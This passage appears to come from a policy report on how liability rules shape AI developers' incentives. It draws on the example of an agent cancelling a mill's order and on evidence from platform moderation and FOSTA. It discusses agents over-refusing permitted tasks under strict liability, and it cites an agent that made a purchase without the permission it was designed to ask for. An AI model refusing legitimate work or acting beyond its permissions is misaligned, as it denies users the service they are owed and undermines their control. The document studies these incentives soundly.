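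An investigation could show who is right, but the developer has little reason to pay for one. If it costs €30, the developer can't earn that back unless the claim would come up in more than 30 later tasks, although users and the developer together would benefit if it came up in more than six. A takedown rule therefore rewards fast blocking more than careful investigation. This helps the innocent mill, but it would also help a supplier that wanted to hide a real conviction.

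### Why a company might prefer not to look

Under knowledge-based liability, a company also isn't liable for the first harm if it didn't know of the problem, and monitoring can expose it to liability by giving it that knowledge. The early rulings on CompuServe and Prodigy had a similar effect, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports Section 230, calls the "moderator's dilemma".

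Suppose the developer in the model could add a filter that costs 2 cents per task, flags 5% of tasks as suspicious and catches 60% of the false claims. Once the filter flags a claim, the developer has reason to doubt it, so it is safest to drop the task. The developer's average earnings per task would fall from €1.00 to €0.93, so it does better without the filter, even though the filter would turn an overall loss of €3 per task into an overall gain of €1.53. Developers have the same reason to avoid keeping detailed logs if courts treat a company as knowing whatever its logs contain.

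Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk that companies take on by looking for problems. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith, though it must still act on what it finds. Courts could also judge a company by what a reasonable company would have discovered, so that not knowing wouldn't excuse it. In the model, this test would bring the developer's incentives close to those under negligence.

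### What the model leaves out

Many victims never collect anything, because they don't discover that an AI agent caused their loss, can't prove it, or find that the company has no money left. Under negligence, checking remains the developer's best choice as long as the developer pays for more than 2.5% of the harm it carelessly causes. Under strict liability, the developer checks if it pays for between about 3% and 67% of the harm it causes, and refuses only above that. So the prediction that strict liability leads to refusals assumes that most victims are paid, which seems unlikely for small losses.

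For the mill, the share could be zero. If courts don't compensate purely financial loss, negligence gives the developer the same incentive as immunity. The mill's own conduct could also defeat its claim. Haykel (2025) notes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that four US states and the District of Columbia bar victims from recovering anything if they are even 1% at fault. The mill could lose its whole claim there if it accepted a large cancellation without querying it. Haykel suggests making the developer prove that it took care if its agent departed from published best practice, which would help more victims collect.

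Court costs and mistakes have the opposite effect. Cato cites a 2019 estimate that asking a judge to dismiss a case early usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, and that a full lawsuit can cost hundreds of thousands. In the model, 50,000 checked tasks earn the developer €40,000 and still leave about 150 victims. If one victim sues and the developer spends €40,000 getting the case dismissed, it loses all of those earnings. High legal costs can therefore make refusal attractive even to a developer that takes proper care and wins every case. This supports the worry that the Ninth Circuit's ruling on appeals will make companies more cautious.

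Reputation can make a company careful even without liability. Under immunity, the developer would run the check if each harmful mistake cost it about €12 in future business, but its customers may never hear what happened to the mill. Competition can make matters worse, because a rival that skips the check leaves its users 80 cents better off per task. Users would care more about checking if mistakes also hurt them, as when the bakery owner lost a good supplier.

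Insurance preserves the incentive to check if premiums fall when the agent checks, but a flat premium removes it. Haykel raises a similar concern about no-fault funds, which would compensate victims quickly without a lawsuit but might lead developers to spend less on safety. One possible model is the American oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from the company responsible.

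### Collateral censorship

Scholars of online speech described the over-caution problem before AI agents existed. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, uses the term collateral censorship for cases where a government pressures one party to control what another says. A website under such pressure will block too much, because losing a few speakers barely affects its business, while repeated liability for strangers' speech could ruin it.

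Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains this problem more precisely. Anyone may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, but a website will drop speech sooner than the speaker would, because it benefits less from the speech and may face different risks. The developer's 20% share in the model creates the same kind of gap in incentives.

Balkin and Wu both limit the argument. Balkin sees no special problem when a newspaper is liable for its own reporter, because the paper has an interest in defending what it publishes. Wu would reject immunity for a company that is really the speaker, even if the story started elsewhere, and criticises courts for focusing on who made the story up. Wu would also reject immunity when the duty belongs specifically to the intermediary, such as an internet provider's promise to scan email for viruses. An agent's own written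 report fits the exception for speakers fairly well, and a deployer's promise to ask before every cancellation fits the exception for an intermediary's own duties.

There are good reasons to treat an agent's actions differently from a host's decisions about speech. If the agent declines to cancel the mill's order, it does not suppress anyone's speech. The bakery owner is also the company's customer, so a refusal may hurt the company more than deleting a stranger's post hurts a forum.

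The case is weaker when an agent relays information. If developers trained agents to ignore every anonymous accusation, and most buyers relied on those agents, true warnings could stay online but reach few buyers. Wu's point about incentives also applies beyond speech. A company that pays for all the harm but receives a fifth of the benefit has a reason to turn down useful purchases as well as lawful posts.

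### What happened to online services

The most detailed evidence on takedown comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million in a public archive, covering six months of 2013. Reviewers found 28.4% of the sample questionable, for example because the request didn't clearly identify the work or the use might have been lawful. About one request in 25 targeted material that didn't match the work at all, such as a notice about a song by the singer Usher that targeted a film called *House of Usher*.

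In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, and 36.8% of the remaining requests were questionable.

These percentages describe requests, so they don't show how much lawful material Google removed. Almost all the requests in the archive concerned Google's web search, so they are limited evidence about other services. A commentary on a University of Akron blog dismissed the study as overblown and its data as incomplete. But some of the gaps probably made the requests look better than they were, because Google withheld some that it had rejected. The study's interviews are more direct evidence on the model's prediction about companies. Many services told Urban and colleagues that they erred towards removal to avoid risking the company over a dispute, and that users seldom sent counter-notices.

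Newer European figures also suggest that platforms often remove too much. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People mostly appeal decisions they consider wrong, so the error rate for all decisions is presumably lower. Liability may also have had little influence on these decisions, since 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. However, a company may write strict terms partly to avoid lawsuits.

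Platforms also leave up a lot of material that they should remove. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes that users brought to this independent body. Applying the platforms' own rules, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of the removals it reviewed and in 63% of the cases where the platform had left content up. These figures exclude the many cases it decided by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content.

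For *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 posts that its lawyers considered very likely illegal. Platforms removed 44% after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Even after HateAid had used every available complaint procedure, the total reached only 57%. The sample isn't representative, but the result is evidence against the idea that hosts delete whatever anyone complains about. One plausible explanation is that the threat of liability is weak because few victims sue.

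Platforms also behaved very differently under the same law, so a company's policy can evidently matter as much as the liability rule. X removed 74% of the posts that HateAid reported to it, and YouTube removed 32%. Facebook's removal rate after a simple report fell from 65% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, and HateAid notes that Meta had loosened its moderation rules in January 2025.

### FOSTA and the closing of Craigslist's personal ads

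The 2018 American law FOSTA offers evidence of what happens when a legislature narrows an immunity. It removed some of Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking, and created new criminal penalties and a right to sue. Within two days of the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads section, including the ads of people looking for a partner. TheBlaze's *Craigslist pulls personal ads section after Congress passes new sex trafficking law* (2018) quotes the company's explanation that it "can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services". Reddit also banned several communities.

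Companies reacted to the threat long before anyone had paid damages. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's main new criminal provision by March 2021. One person had sought damages under it, and the court had dismissed that case. Craigslist closed one section, apparently because losing it mattered less than the risk to the rest of the business. Similarly, a developer under strict liability loses least by refusing.

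FOSTA's wider effects are harder to isolate. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, five days before the law took effect, and GAO attributes similar sites' moves overseas to both the seizure and the law. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk, because they lost websites they had used to advertise and communicate. Cato adds that platforms removed sex education and safety advice. Both sources criticize the law, but Craigslist's closure of its section is strong evidence by itself because the company gave its reason at the time.

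### No direct evidence on training

None of this evidence is about AI training. No published study appears to show a developer making an AI model more or less cautious because a liability rule changed, so the theory's predictions about agents remain untested.

Liability may also affect model training more broadly than content moderation. A platform can delete one post, but a developer that penalises wrongful cancellations in training may also make the model hesitate over ordinary refunds. If the developer sells the same model in many countries, the strictest large market could set the model's level of caution everywhere, though deployers might offset some of this with their own settings.

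Researchers also have far less data on agents. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) could analyse 439 million explanations of moderation decisions from eight very large platforms because European law requires platforms to file them. Developers publish no comparable record of the tasks their agents refuse.

The EU's new product liability rules may provide a first test of whether liability influences training, because they cover the loss of a consumer's private data but not a business's lost order. If it does, agents should become more careful about deleting personal files than about cancelling business orders. Researchers could give agents the same set of both kinds of task before and after the rules start to apply. But developers often update their models for other reasons, so the cause of any difference might be hard to establish.

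### Protection in return for good practice

A safe harbour could protect companies that meet a safety standard, whether or not anyone has complained. Haykel examines two such bills. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit developers, and developers that passed would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish detailed documentation, and the professionals would be responsible for the results. Neither bill would change much for the mill, because its loss is purely financial and the baker using the agent is not a licensed professional.

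If a certificate required real checking, the developer in the model would make the same choice as under negligence. It would also know the standard in advance, and it might get weak lawsuits dismissed sooner. That could remove much of the pressure to refuse.

A badly written standard would encourage box-ticking. Suppose the developer could qualify by showing users a warning that takes 10 cents' worth of their time and prevents 5% of the harm. The developer would earn 98 cents per task, compared with 80 cents with a proper check, while everyone together would lose €2.70. Once certified, it would have almost no reason to do better.

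Haykel gives several reasons why standards might slip. Auditors need clients, so they may compete by being lenient. Audit methods can become outdated within weeks or months, and the attorney general may not have the expertise to notice. The schemes are also voluntary, so the riskiest developers could stay out. To show how little a company's own tests can prove, Haykel cites the agent that bought the $31.43 eggs without asking permission, even though OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases.

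More limited protection might work better. One option in the report is to cap damages. Under strict liability with a cap of €200 per victim, the developer would earn 20 cents by checking and lose €3 by acting unchecked. Any cap between about €12 and €267 would favour checking, but victims would bear any losses above the cap. Another option is to protect the developer only against claims from customers who have agreed to a contract. Outsiders could still sue, which is fairer to the mill, but if the developer were strictly liable to them, it would still have its reason to refuse.

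Auditors could make box-ticking harder by testing agents on pages that contain false accusations and true warnings, and by counting unfinished tasks as well as harmful actions. They would have to change the pages often, because developers could train for the test. They would also have to compare the results with samples from real logs.
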